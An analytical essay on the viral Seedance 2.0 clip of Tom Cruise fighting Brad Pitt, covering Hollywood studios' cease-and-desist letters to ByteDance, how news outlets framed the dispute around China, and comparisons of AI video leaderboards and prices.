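# The Seedance 2.0 Cruise–Pitt video as a story of a Chinese company shaking Hollywood

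## The clip, the company behind the tool and Hollywood's first response

Seedance 2.0 is an artificial intelligence model that generates short videos with sound. ByteDance, the Beijing-based company that created TikTok, launched it in China in February 2026. The same week, the Irish filmmaker Ruairi Robinson posted a 15-second clip on X in which lifelike copies of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fight each other, and said he had made it with a two-line prompt. Within ten days, five Hollywood studios and their trade body, the Motion Picture Association (MPA), had sent ByteDance formal demands to stop using the studios' work.

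Many news outlets presented the Cruise–Pitt video as the story of a Chinese company shaking Hollywood. Other commentators thought that ByteDance was an easy target, or that Hollywood's real troubles lay elsewhere. They all relied on the same few facts, though reports differed on some of them, especially the dates.

### ByteDance after the TikTok sale

Americans already knew ByteDance as the owner of TikTok, and American politicians had spent years trying to separate the two. They partly succeeded in January 2026, when a new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over the app's US operations. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each hold 15% of it, Fortune (2026) reported. ByteDance is the largest single shareholder, with 19.9%, according to Yicai's *TikTok Sets Up US JV With China's ByteDance Owning Largest Single Stake*, though Americans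 have a majority on the board.

ByteDance also kept the businesses that bring in most of the money. Companies it owns outright still run TikTok's e-commerce, advertising and marketing in the United States. TechRadar's *'This is unacceptable'*, a report on the Cruise–Pitt clip, therefore went too far in calling ByteDance TikTok's "former parent". The joint venture covers only the short-video app in the United States. Seedance comes from ByteDance's own research team, Seed, and the sale gave the American investors no say over it.

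### What Seedance 2.0 takes in and produces

Seedance 2.0 can generate video from a text description, and it also accepts images, sound and existing footage. The Seed team's technical report, *Seedance 2.0* (2026), lists a limit of nine images, three video clips and three audio clips as reference material. The model returns between 4 and 15 seconds of video at 480p or 720p, both below full high definition. It generates speech, sound effects and music together with the picture. Users can also give it a finished clip and ask it to replace a character or continue the action.

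A Seedance 2.0 user can supply a reference video and have the new clip copy its movement or camera work. A convincing fight scene might therefore start from a typed sentence or from footage of people actually fighting, and a viewer who sees only the result can't easily tell which.

ByteDance reports some of its largest gains in movement. On the company's own benchmark, which scores clips from 1 to 5, Seedance 2.0 got 3.75 for motion in text-to-video. Its predecessor got 2.39, and the best competitor, Kling 3.0 from the Chinese company Kuaishou, got 3.10. A company's scores for its own product deserve some suspicion, but Seedance 2.0 also led an outside ranking. On 8 April 2026, it was 79 points ahead of Google's Veo 3.1 in the text-to-video table on Arena, a site where people choose between two clips without knowing which model made which. ByteDance also admitted flaws, including distorted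 sound, small deformations and lips that drift out of sync when several people speak.

ByteDance's launch announcement, *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026), says that anyone who wants to use a real person's portrait as a reference must first verify their identity or have legal authorization. As worded, the rule applies to portraits that users supply and does not mention famous names typed into a prompt.

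### Robinson's post and Reese's reply

The clip shows Cruise and Pitt fighting in a ruined landscape, which TechRadar described as a wrecked city bridge and Barbara Ortutay of the Associated Press as a post-apocalyptic wasteland. "This was a 2 line prompt in seedance 2," Robinson wrote, in a post that the Australian magazine Information Age reproduced. He joked that if the people who say Hollywood is "cooked" are right, perhaps they are cooked too, and ended with "idk" (I don't know). Most of the alarm came from his claim about the prompt, because two lines of text would replace a great deal of paid work. Critics soon questioned whether the prompt really explained the clip.

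Rhett Reese, a co-writer of *Deadpool & Wolverine*, made headlines when he shared the post and wrote, "I hate to say it. It's likely over for us." When a fan objected that the clip looked terrible, Reese replied that very soon one person at a computer would be able to make a film indistinguishable from a Hollywood release. He added that the film would be tremendous if that person had Christopher Nolan's talent.

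Some readers took this as enthusiasm, or at least flippancy, and Reese corrected them. He wrote that he was "terrified" because people he loved stood to lose careers they loved, and he was at risk himself. Deseret News (2026) reported the clarification by 13 February. The A.V. Club, in *Deadpool & Wolverine writer thinks Hollywood's "over"*, quoted more of it, including his expectation that Hollywood was about to be "revolutionized/decimated". In the posts the two outlets quoted, Reese wrote about what the technology would do to people in his trade and did not mention China or ByteDance.

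The clip had over 1.2 million views on X as of Thursday 12 February, according to TheWrap's *MPA Demands Seedance 2.0 Halt 'Infringing Activity' After Viral AI Video*, and over 1.3 million at some later point, according to KinoCheck's *Tom Cruise Fights Brad Pitt*. Neither figure includes views of copies elsewhere or people who came across the clip through the news.

### Which came first, the clip or the launch

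Robinson's post dates from Wednesday 11 February. Information Age reproduced it with that date, and TechRadar embedded a reply from Reese with the same date. The aggregator Particle.news, in *Hollywood Studios Accuse ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 of Massive Copyright Infringement*, reported that the clip was circulating from Tuesday. Time zones may explain the difference, since Tuesday evening in Los Angeles is Wednesday in London and Sydney.

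Sources give different dates for the launch. ByteDance dated its announcement Thursday, 12 February, and a Reuters story in The Standard, *ByteDance's new AI video model goes viral*, also gives that day for the official unveiling. Yet the announcement describes the model as "recently launched". Caixin's *ByteDance Unveils New AI Video Model, Sparking Rally in Chinese Tech Stocks* (2026) had reported the launch on 10 February, and IBTimes UK's *Seedance 2.0* puts it on the 7th. The dates are consistent if the test period is treated as separate from the official launch. The Decoder's *Bytedance shows impressive progress in AI video with Seedance 2.0* described a release to a limited group of users, which probably began around the 7th. If so, Robinson's clip came out of the test, a day before the official launch.

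The tool was still available only in China on 16 February, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Top Hollywood screenwriter warns TikTok's new tool is at the gates*, so hardly anyone in Hollywood could use it through official channels. Foreigners looked for other ways to get access, and Lu, in *ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 goes viral as foreign users seek access*, found people who claimed to have made more than $8,000 in two days by reselling Chinese accounts and credits. The studios were therefore responding mostly to what they saw on social media rather than to a product that Americans could buy.

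### Nine days of statements and letters

The MPA responded first, on Thursday 12 February. Its chairman, Charles Rivkin, accused "the Chinese AI service Seedance 2.0" of using American copyrighted works without permission "on a massive scale" and "in a single day". He wrote that ByteDance had launched the service without meaningful safeguards (filters and rules that stop a model from producing protected characters or real people), and told the company to stop at once. Ortutay's report dates the statement to a Tuesday, but the Motion Picture Association (2026) dated it Thursday.

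On Friday the 13th, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA said it stood with the studios and objected to the use of its members' voices and faces. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative groups that includes the union, called on the authorities to use every available legal tool. Disney went further the same day and sent a cease-and-desist letter, which formally demands an end to an alleged violation and may precede or replace a lawsuit. Axios's *Scoop* (2026) quotes Disney's lawyer David Singer describing a "virtual smash-and-grab" of the company's characters. The letter cited clips of Spider-Man, Darth Vader, Grogu (Baby Yoda) and Peter Griffin from *Family Guy*.

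Paramount Skydance followed with a letter on Saturday, according to MediaNews4U (2026). The works it listed included *South Park*, *SpongeBob SquarePants*, *Star Trek* and *The Godfather*. Paramount objected to both the model's output and its training data, calling it "self-evident" that ByteDance had trained its models on Paramount's work, according to TheWrap's *Paramount Insists ByteDance Stop Use of Copyrighted Material to Train AI Models*.

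ByteDance responded over the weekend that it respected intellectual property, had "heard the concerns" and was strengthening its current safeguards against unauthorized use of intellectual property and likeness "by users". Ortutay dates the statement to Sunday 15 February, while TheWrap and Information Age date it to Monday. By then it was already Monday in Beijing and Sydney. The company did not answer when Information Age asked whether it had trained the model on copyrighted material.

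The letters continued after ByteDance's promise, and the next ones attacked it. On Tuesday the 17th, Warner Bros. Discovery sent one about its DC superheroes and *Game of Thrones*. Its legal executive Wayne Smith rejected the idea that users were the root of the problem, arguing that ByteDance had chosen to build Seedance "pre-loaded" with the studio's characters. He asked why the company had released the model without safeguards if it could add them so quickly. Smith also took a personal jab at the recipient, ByteDance general counsel John Rogovin, who used to hold the same job at Warner Bros., according to TheWrap's *Warner Bros. Condemns ByteDance AI Videos of DC Superheroes, 'Game of Thrones'*.

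Netflix sent its letter on the same Tuesday and was the first studio to threaten "immediate litigation". Most of the letter concerned clips based on *Stranger Things*, *Squid Game*, *KPop Demon Hunters* and *Bridgerton*. TheWrap's *Netflix Slams ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 as a 'High-Speed Piracy Engine'* reports that Netflix also accused ByteDance of promoting such material on its official accounts with *Bridgerton* hashtags. If true, that would weaken the defence that users alone were to blame. Sony probably sent its letter, in which it warned against "delayed or half-baked measures", on Wednesday the 18th. That date comes from *Hollywood Escalates Against ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 as Netflix Threatens Immediate Lawsuit*, on the aggregator Particle.news.

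On Friday 20 February the MPA sent ByteDance a letter of its own, the association's first cease-and-desist letter to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0*. The MPA wanted "far more than general statements" and gave ByteDance until 27 February to explain in writing what it had done.

Axios listed five studios that had sent letters by 20 February: Disney, Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount, Netflix and Sony. Universal and Amazon's film business were not on the list, but both belong to the MPA, so its letter covered their works too. Universal's parent company had already joined Disney in suing an AI company, Midjourney, the previous June.

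In early March the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026) knew of no notable lawsuit over Seedance 2.0. The dispute had so far consisted of letters and public pressure.

### Characters and faces

The letters and statements contain two complaints that news reports often treated as one. The studios, which own characters such as Spider-Man and Darth Vader, complain of copyright infringement. They argue that ByteDance copied their films to train the model and that the model then produced further copies. The performers object to the use of their likeness, meaning a person's recognisable face, body or voice. Copyright does not protect a face. In the United States, that protection comes mainly from state laws on the right of publicity, and the claim usually belongs to the person shown.

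Many clips raise both issues at once. Information Age mentioned a generated Bryan Cranston playing Walter White, which involves both an actor's face and a character from *Breaking Bad*. SAG-AFTRA blurred the distinction further when it listed the use of voices and likenesses as part of the "infringement", the usual word for a breach of copyright.

The Cruise–Pitt clip mostly concerns likeness. Reports identified the two men in it as Cruise and Pitt and named no character that a studio owns. The clip that set off the alarm is thus a weak example of what the studios were complaining about, and they relied on other videos in their letters. Kimberlee Weatherall, who co-directs a centre for AI governance at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that 15-second clips were perhaps too short to infringe a storyline, but that characters were another matter. She thought the people whom such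 videos imitate deserved more attention than Disney's commercial losses.

### What a news frame is

Journalists had to choose whether to put the actors, the studios, the technology or the company's nationality first. Media scholars call the result a frame. In *Framing* (1993), the American political communication scholar Robert Entman defined framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more prominent, so as to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it and what to do about it. A single story may cover only some of these, and its frame need not contain anything false.

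The South China Morning Post covered the 15-second clip under the headline *Hollywood shaken by Brad Pitt-Tom Cruise fight video made with Chinese AI*, which presents an industry as the victim and a foreign technology as the cause. In the article, Rivkin's demand that ByteDance stop serves as both the judgment and the proposed remedy. The article says the MPA called out the video itself, but Rivkin's statement did not mention any particular clip.

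The A.V. Club's headline describes a screenwriter despairing "after seeing another crappy AI video". The article presents the problem as hype, caused by people in the film business with low standards, and leaves readers little to do except wait for the excitement to pass. It identifies ByteDance as the creator of TikTok and does not use the words "China" or "Chinese".

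## How news outlets told the story, from Breitbart to Al Jazeera

Breitbart, a conservative American news site, published its story on 13 February, two days after Robinson's post. It said in the headline that ByteDance backed the clip, and in the article that the company had produced and released it. In fact, Robinson had posted it on X himself. Breitbart also attributed Robinson's remark about the "2 line prompt" to Reese.

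Both mistakes leave Robinson out. If ByteDance released the clip and Reese described the prompt, the story is about an American screenwriter reacting to what a Chinese company did. Attributing the description to Reese also makes him seem to know how the clip was made, when he had only seen it online and been frightened by it.

The right names were easy to find at the time. Deseret News credited Robinson with both the clip and the remark on the same day Breitbart published its report. Sharma's Variety India article, *Why the Tom Cruise vs. Brad Pitt ‘Fight’ Video Has Hollywood Worried*, quoted Robinson's post in full under his name. TheWrap's *ByteDance Is Hollywood’s Latest AI Boogeyman* also attributed the remark to him.

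Little supports the claim that ByteDance backed the clip, if "backed" means that it commissioned, paid for or published it. The tool was still limited to China when Robinson posted the clip, so someone must have given or sold him access, and that could have been the company. But giving him an account would not amount to producing his video. Netflix did complain about ByteDance's official accounts, but that complaint concerned *Bridgerton*. ByteDance backed the clip only in the loose sense that it built the tool and chose what safeguards to release it with.

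Other outlets were also unclear about who made the video, though less badly. Eastern Eye attributed it to the company in its headline, *ByteDance's AI video of Brad Pitt and Tom Cruise sparks alarm*, but the article says that Robinson shared it. Some reports credited the software. Deseret News wrote that, by Robinson's account, the tool had generated the scene "entirely on its own", but his post mentioned only a two-line prompt. Sharma instead credited Robinson, writing that he "whipped it up".

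The articles compared here are a selection, not a representative sample, so they show how widely the versions differed but not which version most people read.

### The MPA's choice of words

Rivkin's statement of 12 February gave reporters a contrast between a "Chinese AI service" and "US copyrighted works", and accused ByteDance of disregarding law that "underpins millions of American jobs". The South China Morning Post printed all three phrases. The word "Chinese" makes the dispute easier to understand as one country taking from another, which is useful to a trade body that wants help from American politicians. It adds nothing to the complaint itself, because copying Spider-Man without permission would raise the same legal question if the service came from California.

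Rivkin also blamed the service itself. He said Seedance 2.0 "has engaged in" unauthorized use, without mentioning the people who typed the prompts. Three or four days later, ByteDance attributed the misuse to them, promising to prevent misuse "by users". Breitbart went further than Rivkin by describing a company releasing a video.

It is harder to say to what extent news outlets took the label "Chinese" from the MPA. Ortutay's Associated Press report is a useful check because it quotes the same statement. She began her quotation just after the words "the Chinese AI service Seedance 2.0" and named the tool herself. The word "Chinese" appears nowhere in her article, though it calls ByteDance "Beijing-based" and mentions that the tool was available only in China. She kept the MPA's line about the threat to American jobs.

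Other reporters used the word "Chinese" in their own voice. Deseret News called ByteDance "the Chinese parent company of TikTok". The Tribune News Service report in the South China Morning Post mentions a "Chinese parent" before it gets to Rivkin's statement. Caixin Global (2026), the English-language service of the Chinese business publisher Caixin, wrote of "the Chinese tech giant's Seedance 2.0" in a report on the American complaints on 14 February. Caixin had no reason to help the MPA cast China as a villain. For years journalists have briefly explained who owns TikTok, and they usually mention that the owner is Chinese.

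The wording of some headlines may show the MPA's influence. Most reporters called the company Chinese in the body of their articles, but several headlines called the product Chinese, as Rivkin did, including the South China Morning Post's "Chinese AI". The editors may have picked this up from him. They may also have wanted a short phrase that needed no explanation, because many readers would not recognise the names ByteDance and Seedance, and that reason alone would be enough to explain the wording.

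Other complaints did not draw the contrast. In the passages that Ortutay quoted, SAG-AFTRA accused Seedance 2.0 of disregarding "law, ethics, industry standards and basic principles of consent" and did not mention a country. In its cease-and-desist letter of 20 February, quoted by Axios, the MPA referred to "Seedance producing material that clearly infringes on our members' rights". That letter was meant for a lawyer at ByteDance, whereas the first statement was meant for the public.

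### One article under two headlines

News agencies such as Tribune and the Associated Press sell the same article to many outlets, and each outlet can write its own headline. Readers can therefore compare how outlets framed almost the same text.

The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, ran the Tribune article during the week of the launch and told readers that the fight video was "made with Chinese AI". The Malaysian newspaper The Star ran the same article on 18 February under the headline *Viral AI video of Brad Pitt fighting Tom Cruise shakes Hollywood* (2026), which does not mention China. The opening paragraphs are almost identical, and both refer to TikTok's "Chinese parent". The editors who chose to emphasize the nationality worked in Hong Kong, so "Chinese" in a headline is not reliable evidence of American hostility.

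The Associated Press article went through a similar change. The Business Journal (2026), a local business newspaper, published it on 16 February with a headline about Hollywood groups condemning ByteDance's video generator over copyright. Fortune published it the same day with a headline quoting a top screenwriter's warning that "TikTok's new tool is at the gates". In the article, Ortutay correctly calls ByteDance the creator of TikTok but does not call Seedance a TikTok product, so the headline's wording was probably Fortune's own. Fortune illustrated the article with a picture of women in masks walking past ByteDance's Beijing headquarters in August 2020, rather than an image from the clip.

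Military.com went further on 15 February with the headline *Tom Cruise vs Brad Pitt Deepfake Sparks Copyright Fight With TikTok* (2026). The studios' fight was with ByteDance, not TikTok. They addressed their letters to ByteDance, as the article correctly says of Disney's.

Editors presumably used TikTok's name because everyone knows it. It is also associated with years of argument about Chinese ownership and American security, so "TikTok's new tool" can suggest a Chinese threat to an American reader without the word "Chinese". A search for that word would therefore undercount the headlines that relied on the national angle. The Guardian's headline named Seedance, which was less associated with that argument. Information Age named both the tool and the country, calling it "China's Seedance".

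### When China explains something

If an article still makes sense without the company's nationality, the nationality is a label rather than an explanation. This is true of the Tribune report, whose events would be the same if ByteDance were Korean. In other reports, China is the reason the events happened or the reason they matter, and the article would not make sense without it.

The BBC's report reached Kenyan readers on 20 February through Capital Business, which republished it as *The Chinese AI app sending Hollywood into a panic* (2026). It quotes nobody from Hollywood. It does quote Jan-Willem Blom of the creative studio Videostate, the AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell, the Singaporean animation producer David Kwok and Shaanan Cohney, a computing researcher at the University of Melbourne. It also draws on a newsletter by the China analyst Bill Bishop. The report doesn't mention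 the Cruise–Pitt clip. Its examples are Spider-Man, Deadpool and Will Smith, whom Seedance users showed eating spaghetti and then fighting a spaghetti monster.

The filmmakers in the article are cheerful about the tool, despite the panic in the headline. Blom said its output looked "straight out of a real production pipeline". Kwok compared it to having a cinematographer who specialised in action films. He had in mind micro-dramas, the very short serials popular in Asia, where about $140,000 may have to cover as many as 80 episodes. Producers on such budgets stick to romance and family stories because effects cost too much, and Kwok expected AI to let them try science fiction and action. The panic in the headline comes from the studios' letters and wider worries about creative work.

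The BBC article has a section on China headed "Is China racing ahead?" Cohney thought Seedance showed Chinese models "at the very least matching" the best available. The BBC also mentioned DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap language model had caused a similar stir a year earlier, and described Beijing's investment in chips, automation and generative AI. The article includes a photograph of humanoid robots in a Shanghai factory, though these are unrelated to film.

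However, the BBC did not blame China for the copyright trouble, which it said was "not unique to the Chinese firm". It listed American disputes, including the New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Cohney suspected that Seedance's developers had known the risk and bent the rules for "marketing clout", a motive that any company could have. Mitchell proposed clear labels, systems for licensing and payment, and a way for people to contest misuse, all of which would apply to every developer. The BBC's account thus uses China to explain why the technology improved so fast, but not to explain the copying, a distinction that the headline cannot convey.

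Axios' *Hollywood's copyright fight meets China's AI boom* (2026), published on 19 February, opens by calling Hollywood perhaps the "first significant casualty" of China's effort to catch up with the United States in AI. According to the article, Chinese models threaten an expensive and risky business like film by undercutting American rivals on price and speed, and they have fewer guardrails, especially for copyrighted material and likeness. These claims concern a whole national industry, and a 15-second video could at most illustrate them. The article also says that Seedance 2.0 "generated" the clip, which is true of the software but again omits Robinson's role.

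A day later, Axios reported on the MPA's letter and called ByteDance "a major AI firm", a label that also fits American companies. Axios's framing of the dispute thus changed within two days, depending on whether it was analyzing competition or reporting on a legal document.

The Israeli news site Ynet came closest to attributing the event to a country. Its headline, *China delivers another ‘DeepSeek moment’*, names China as the actor and adds "this time for Hollywood". The comparison presents the new video tool as a second case of Chinese engineers surprising an American industry that thought it was ahead, so readers who remembered DeepSeek already knew how to react. The article then warns Hollywood to watch its back and connects the copyright dispute with a race for AI dominance.

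The Ankler's *When Pitt Fought Cruise*, an analysis in a Hollywood trade newsletter on 25 February, used the language of war but did not present China as the attacker. Its subtitle calls the clip ByteDance's "AI reconnaissance strike" and warns of "the next attack". The first phrase implies that ByteDance ordered Robinson's post, but nothing suggests that it did. The phrase fits the launch as a whole better, if one thinks the company was testing how Hollywood would respond. Rivkin demanded that ByteDance stop, while The Ankler set out four choices for the studios.

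Six of the February reports compare as follows.

| Report | Who or what acts in the headline | Quoted in the report | China's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caixin Global, 14 February | Hollywood, which dislikes ByteDance's tool | SAG-AFTRA | Label for the company |
| South China Morning Post, week of the launch | A video made with Chinese AI | Rivkin; Reese in the headline | Label, moved into the headline |
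| Ortutay, in Fortune, 16 February | A screenwriter, who warns of TikTok's tool | Rivkin, Reese, SAG-AFTRA, ByteDance | Location of the company and of the tool's users |
| The Star, 18 February | A viral AI video | Rivkin | Label for the company |
| Axios, 19 February | Hollywood's copyright fight and China's AI boom | Opens with Axios' own analysis | Explanation of the technology, its price and its weak safeguards |
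| Capital Business (BBC text), 20 February | A Chinese AI app | Blom, Mitchell, Kwok, Cohney, Bishop | Explanation of the technology, but not of the copying |

### The reports about a machine

Many outlets barely mentioned the countries involved. *Viral Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt AI-generated fight scene* (2026), published by The National in Abu Dhabi on 12 February, was one of the earliest of these reports and called the clip a "wake-up call for Hollywood". Its picture captions credit "a filmmaker" with generating the image. The article begins with Matt Shumer, the head of an American AI company, and jokes that he may have prompted an AI to write one of his pieces. This opening presents the fight scene as one of several signs that AI threatens many kinds of work.

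The Daily Beast's *Tom Cruise vs. Brad Pitt AI Fight Is Hollywood’s Worst Nightmare* announces a "techno-revolution" and jokes that the 15-second computer-generated fight mattered more than any of that weekend's cinema releases, including *Wuthering Heights*. The article's opening says that Robinson shared the clip. The New York Times (2026) asked on 16 February why an AI video of the two stars had spooked Hollywood, and its headline names neither ByteDance nor China.

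The version that blames the technology fits Reese's words better than the one that blames a Chinese company. He was afraid of one talented person with a computer, who could live anywhere. If the cause is the technology, stopping ByteDance would only help until another company released something as good. The national version makes the problem look easier to solve because it blames a single, identifiable company.

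The technological frame has its own weakness, because it assumes that the clip is good. The Week's *Pitt vs. Cruise*, a digest of other outlets' coverage, repeated the Daily Beast's view that the video was "virtually indistinguishable from reality". It also included a dissenter, the *Rick and Morty* writer and producer Heather Anne Campbell, who told the New York Times that she had seen nothing good yet and called it "all just garbage". Campbell rejected an assumption that the alarmed reports shared, whatever they blamed. A detail also shifted as the story spread, with Robinson's two-line prompt becoming "a mere two-sentence prompt" in the digest.

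### How Chinese outlets told it

In February, the Chinese business outlet Caixin Global presented the American case without defending ByteDance. It gave its report a mild headline about Hollywood not being a fan of the new tool, but it reported the charge of "rampant copyright infringement" and quoted SAG-AFTRA's condemnation.

State media covered the story differently. On 4 June 2026, the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily (科技日报) published *AI模型进入全球影视工业链路* (roughly, "AI models enter the global film industry's production chain"), a report on the Cannes film festival. It opens with eight films that were made with the help of Seedance 2.0 and shown during the festival. It then describes two short dramas from a Chinese platform as the first Chinese dramas made entirely with AI to get an official Cannes screening. The article does not mention the studios' letters, SAG-AFTRA or the Cruise–Pitt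 clip.

The article quotes the Chinese director Jia Zhangke, who praised the model's progress in keeping characters and spaces consistent, and executives from two Western film companies. The last quotation is from Tan Dai, president of ByteDance's cloud business Volcano Engine, which hosted the event where Jia spoke. Tan said that AI was freeing creators rather than replacing them. The article is therefore better evidence of how ByteDance and the state press wanted people to see Seedance than of what the film world at Cannes thought of it.

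Its most prominent film, the 95-minute *Hell Grind*, came from Higgsfield, an American company. Like the American reports, Science and Technology Daily treated something foreigners had made with a Chinese tool as news about China. It presented the result as a success, while the American reports described a scandal, but both gave more weight to the nationality of the software than to that of the people using it.

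Global Times, a state-run newspaper, was less triumphant than its reputation for nationalism would suggest. In *AI opens new creative doors, raises new concerns across China’s screen industry*, Li and Li (2026) wrote on 17 August that Hollywood was "still catching up" with short dramas while China's producers were already moving on to AI. Their example is *The Inverse Zone*, a monster mystery that some call an AI version of *Stranger Things*. Three people born after 2000 made it, and each of its first three episodes got more than a million likes on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Hu Hai, one of the three, said live-action production had been too expensive for small teams.

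Li and Li also reported that many actors who had benefited from the boom in short dramas were struggling to find work, and that some had changed profession. The use of celebrities' likenesses had caused another argument in China. These problems are close to what Reese and SAG-AFTRA fear, but both the people losing work and the companies replacing them are Chinese, so framing the story as China harming Hollywood leaves those actors out.

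### After February

News outlets continued to present the video as a story about China after the first wave of letters. On 8 March, The Wire China (2026), a magazine about Chinese business, asked whether Chinese AI videos could kill the Hollywood star and called Seedance "China's latest AI sensation". Its illustration was the Cruise–Pitt clip, credited to Robinson, so its leading example of a Chinese AI video was made by an Irishman. Al Jazeera covered the story in April.

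In July, the Miami Herald ran a Los Angeles Times story under the headline *China-backed AI tool behind fake Brad Pitt fight making Hollywood inroads*. Breitbart had presented the clip as backed by ByteDance, while this headline presented the tool as backed by China. The article opens by describing ByteDance as a Chinese tech giant and mentioning a launch event in Santa Monica hosted by a group linked to the Chinese government. Hosting an event is a kind of support, but a reader of the headline might well imagine state money or control.

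By August, outlets were reporting an agreement between ByteDance and the MPA. Chen (2026) covered it for the technology site Engadget in *ByteDance agrees to reel in its AI models to protect Hollywood IPs*, published on August 17, the same day as the Global Times article. The summary beneath the headline identifies ByteDance as TikTok's parent and doesn't mention China.

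## The case that China is the point

The best argument that ByteDance's nationality matters is that American studios have less leverage over a Chinese company when they complain. An American AI company has offices, bank accounts and customers within reach of an American judge, and it needs the goodwill of American politicians. A Chinese company supposedly needs these things less, so it can sell a cheaper tool with fewer restrictions, and keep selling it until filmmakers elsewhere come to see its practices as normal.

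Axios made this case most concisely in an analysis on 19 February. It called cheaper Chinese models an "existential threat" to the film business and quoted Dan Neely, who thought the real issue was "who sets the default". Neely heads Vermillio, which helps performers protect and license their likenesses. Axios took his remark to mean that Beijing might end up controlling the default rules on AI and copyright.

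US senators Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Peter Welch, a Democrat, made a more political version of the argument. In a letter of 16 March, published by Senator Blackburn's office (2026), they told ByteDance's chief executive to shut Seedance down. Their first example was the Cruise–Pitt clip, which they dated to the 24 hours after the model went live on 12 February, though Robinson had posted it on the 11th. The office's press release, *Blackburn, Welch Call on ByteDance to Shut Down ‘Seedance 2.0’*, cites "China's long record of copyright abuses".

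The argument combines claims about price, safeguards, law and culture. All of them depend on Chinese video models being good enough for people outside China to choose them.

### Who leads in AI video

Arena and the research firm Artificial Analysis both rank video models by blind votes and report the results as Elo scores, a system borrowed from chess. A model that is *d* points ahead of another should win 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their contests. An 85-point lead means winning about 62% of the time, a clear but not overwhelming advantage.

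When Robinson posted the clip, American companies held the top places on Arena. Arena (2026) listed Google, OpenAI and xAI in the first seven places on 27 January, and they still held those places on 6 March, before Seedance 2.0 appeared on the list. On 12 May, two Chinese companies led the ranking, with ByteDance first and Alibaba second.

| Date (2026) | Arena's video ranking |
|---|---|
| 27 January | Google and OpenAI level on 1370; Alibaba eighth on 1266 |
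| 6 March | Google first on 1381; Alibaba eighth on 1347 |
| 12 May | ByteDance 1457, Alibaba 1435, Google 1372 |
| About the start of July | Google's Gemini Omni Flash first on 1527 |
| Early September | Alibaba's Wan 3.0 enters in the top three |
| 9–15 November | Seedance 2.0 and 2.5 sixth and seventh, Wan 3.0 eighth |

The July figure comes from *Google Pairs Nano Banana Update With Video API*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch. The last two rows come from the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家), which reported Wan's arrival in September and the November ranking. ByteDance therefore led Arena's text-to-video table for between one and four months. Seedance 2.0 held other leads for longer. It was still first for editing existing video in the summer, and in about August it was nine points ahead of Gemini Omni Flash, close to a tie, on Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard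 (With Audio)*.

ByteDance had a Chinese rival even during its best months. Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 appeared on the leaderboards in early April, while still in a closed test. According to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, another article in The Batch, HappyHorse soon led three of Artificial Analysis' four video categories, while Seedance 2.0 led only the one for animating a still image with sound. In late spring the two models were tied at 1,211 points in Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*. Kuaishou's Kling was third, 112 points behind.

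By October the ranking of the Chinese companies had changed again. The Chinese benchmark SuperCLUE tests how well models turn an image into a video. In its results of 23 October, reported by the technology site Kuai Keji (快科技), the Shanghai company MiniMax came first with 71.46 points, followed by Alibaba with 66.63. ByteDance and Kuaishou tied for third with about 64. SuperCLUE includes foreign models only for comparison, but Google's 67.38 would have put it second.

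A lead that moves between three Chinese companies is better evidence of national strength than one held by ByteDance alone, because it can't be put down to one firm's luck or disregard for copyright. Investors seem to agree. The Chinese technology publication Guangzhui Intelligence (光锥智能) reported that Kuaishou's Kling business completed a funding round in early November that valued it at about $18 billion, and that its shareholders include Tencent, Alibaba's cloud division and Baidu. But the shifting lead also makes the February letters look less important, because if the studios had forced ByteDance to withdraw Seedance for good, people who wanted a Chinese video model could have moved to Alibaba's or Kuaishou's. ByteDance's treatment of Spider-Man also doesn't show how those companies behave.

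### What a second of video costs

Axios' claim about price is mostly wrong for video. The Batch gave Seedance 2.0's price in spring as $0.30 per second, or $0.24 for a faster version. The table compares these with other prices. Artificial Analysis lists prices per minute of 1080p video, so the table divides them by 60. The prices for Seedance and Google's Omni models are for 720p, so small differences aren't very meaningful.

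| Model | Company | Price per second | Period (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | ByteDance (China) | $0.30 | Spring |
| Kling 3.0 Pro | Kuaishou (China) | $0.34 | Late spring |
| Wan 2.6 | Alibaba (China) | $0.15 | Late spring |
| Sora 2 Pro | OpenAI (US) | $0.50 | Late spring |
| Veo 3.1 | Google (US) | $0.40 | Late spring |
| Sora 2 | OpenAI (US) | $0.10 | Late spring |
| Grok Imagine | xAI (US) | $0.07 | Late spring |
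| Gemini Omni Flash | Google (US) | $0.10 | Summer |
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | Google (US) | $0.07 | November |

Seedance undercut the most expensive American models, Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 Pro. But it cost more than four times as much as Grok Imagine, which came first in Artificial Analysis' ranking when it launched, according to The Batch's *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator*. So an American company was already selling a top-ranked video model cheaply before Seedance arrived.

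On 5 November, Google announced 15-second clips and a further price cut of 30% (Nangia, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, 2026). TrustList's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026) calculated the new price at about $0.07 per second. The same day, according to Guangzhui Intelligence, the new model took first place on both of Arena's video boards. Axios' claim does hold at the cheapest end of the market, where the Chinese company Shengshu offered its Vidu Q4 Preview in October from 0.09 yuan per second, a little over one US cent.

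A film producer would hardly notice these differences. At the spring price, 15 seconds of Seedance video cost $4.50 per attempt, and the same length from Google in November cost about $1.04. Failed attempts add to the bill, and Guangzhui Intelligence's tester complained of spending 100 yuan on just a few videos. But with either model, the cost is tiny compared with filming a fight between two stars on a wrecked bridge. People in Hollywood are frightened by how much less software costs than a film crew, and American models have that advantage as much as Chinese ones do.

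### Weaker safeguards

The February clips support Axios' claim about guardrails, at least for Seedance. Ynet reported that ByteDance attributed the clips to a test phase before the launch and said it had since blocked the use of real people's likenesses. In saying so, ByteDance came close to admitting that the test version lacked such safeguards.

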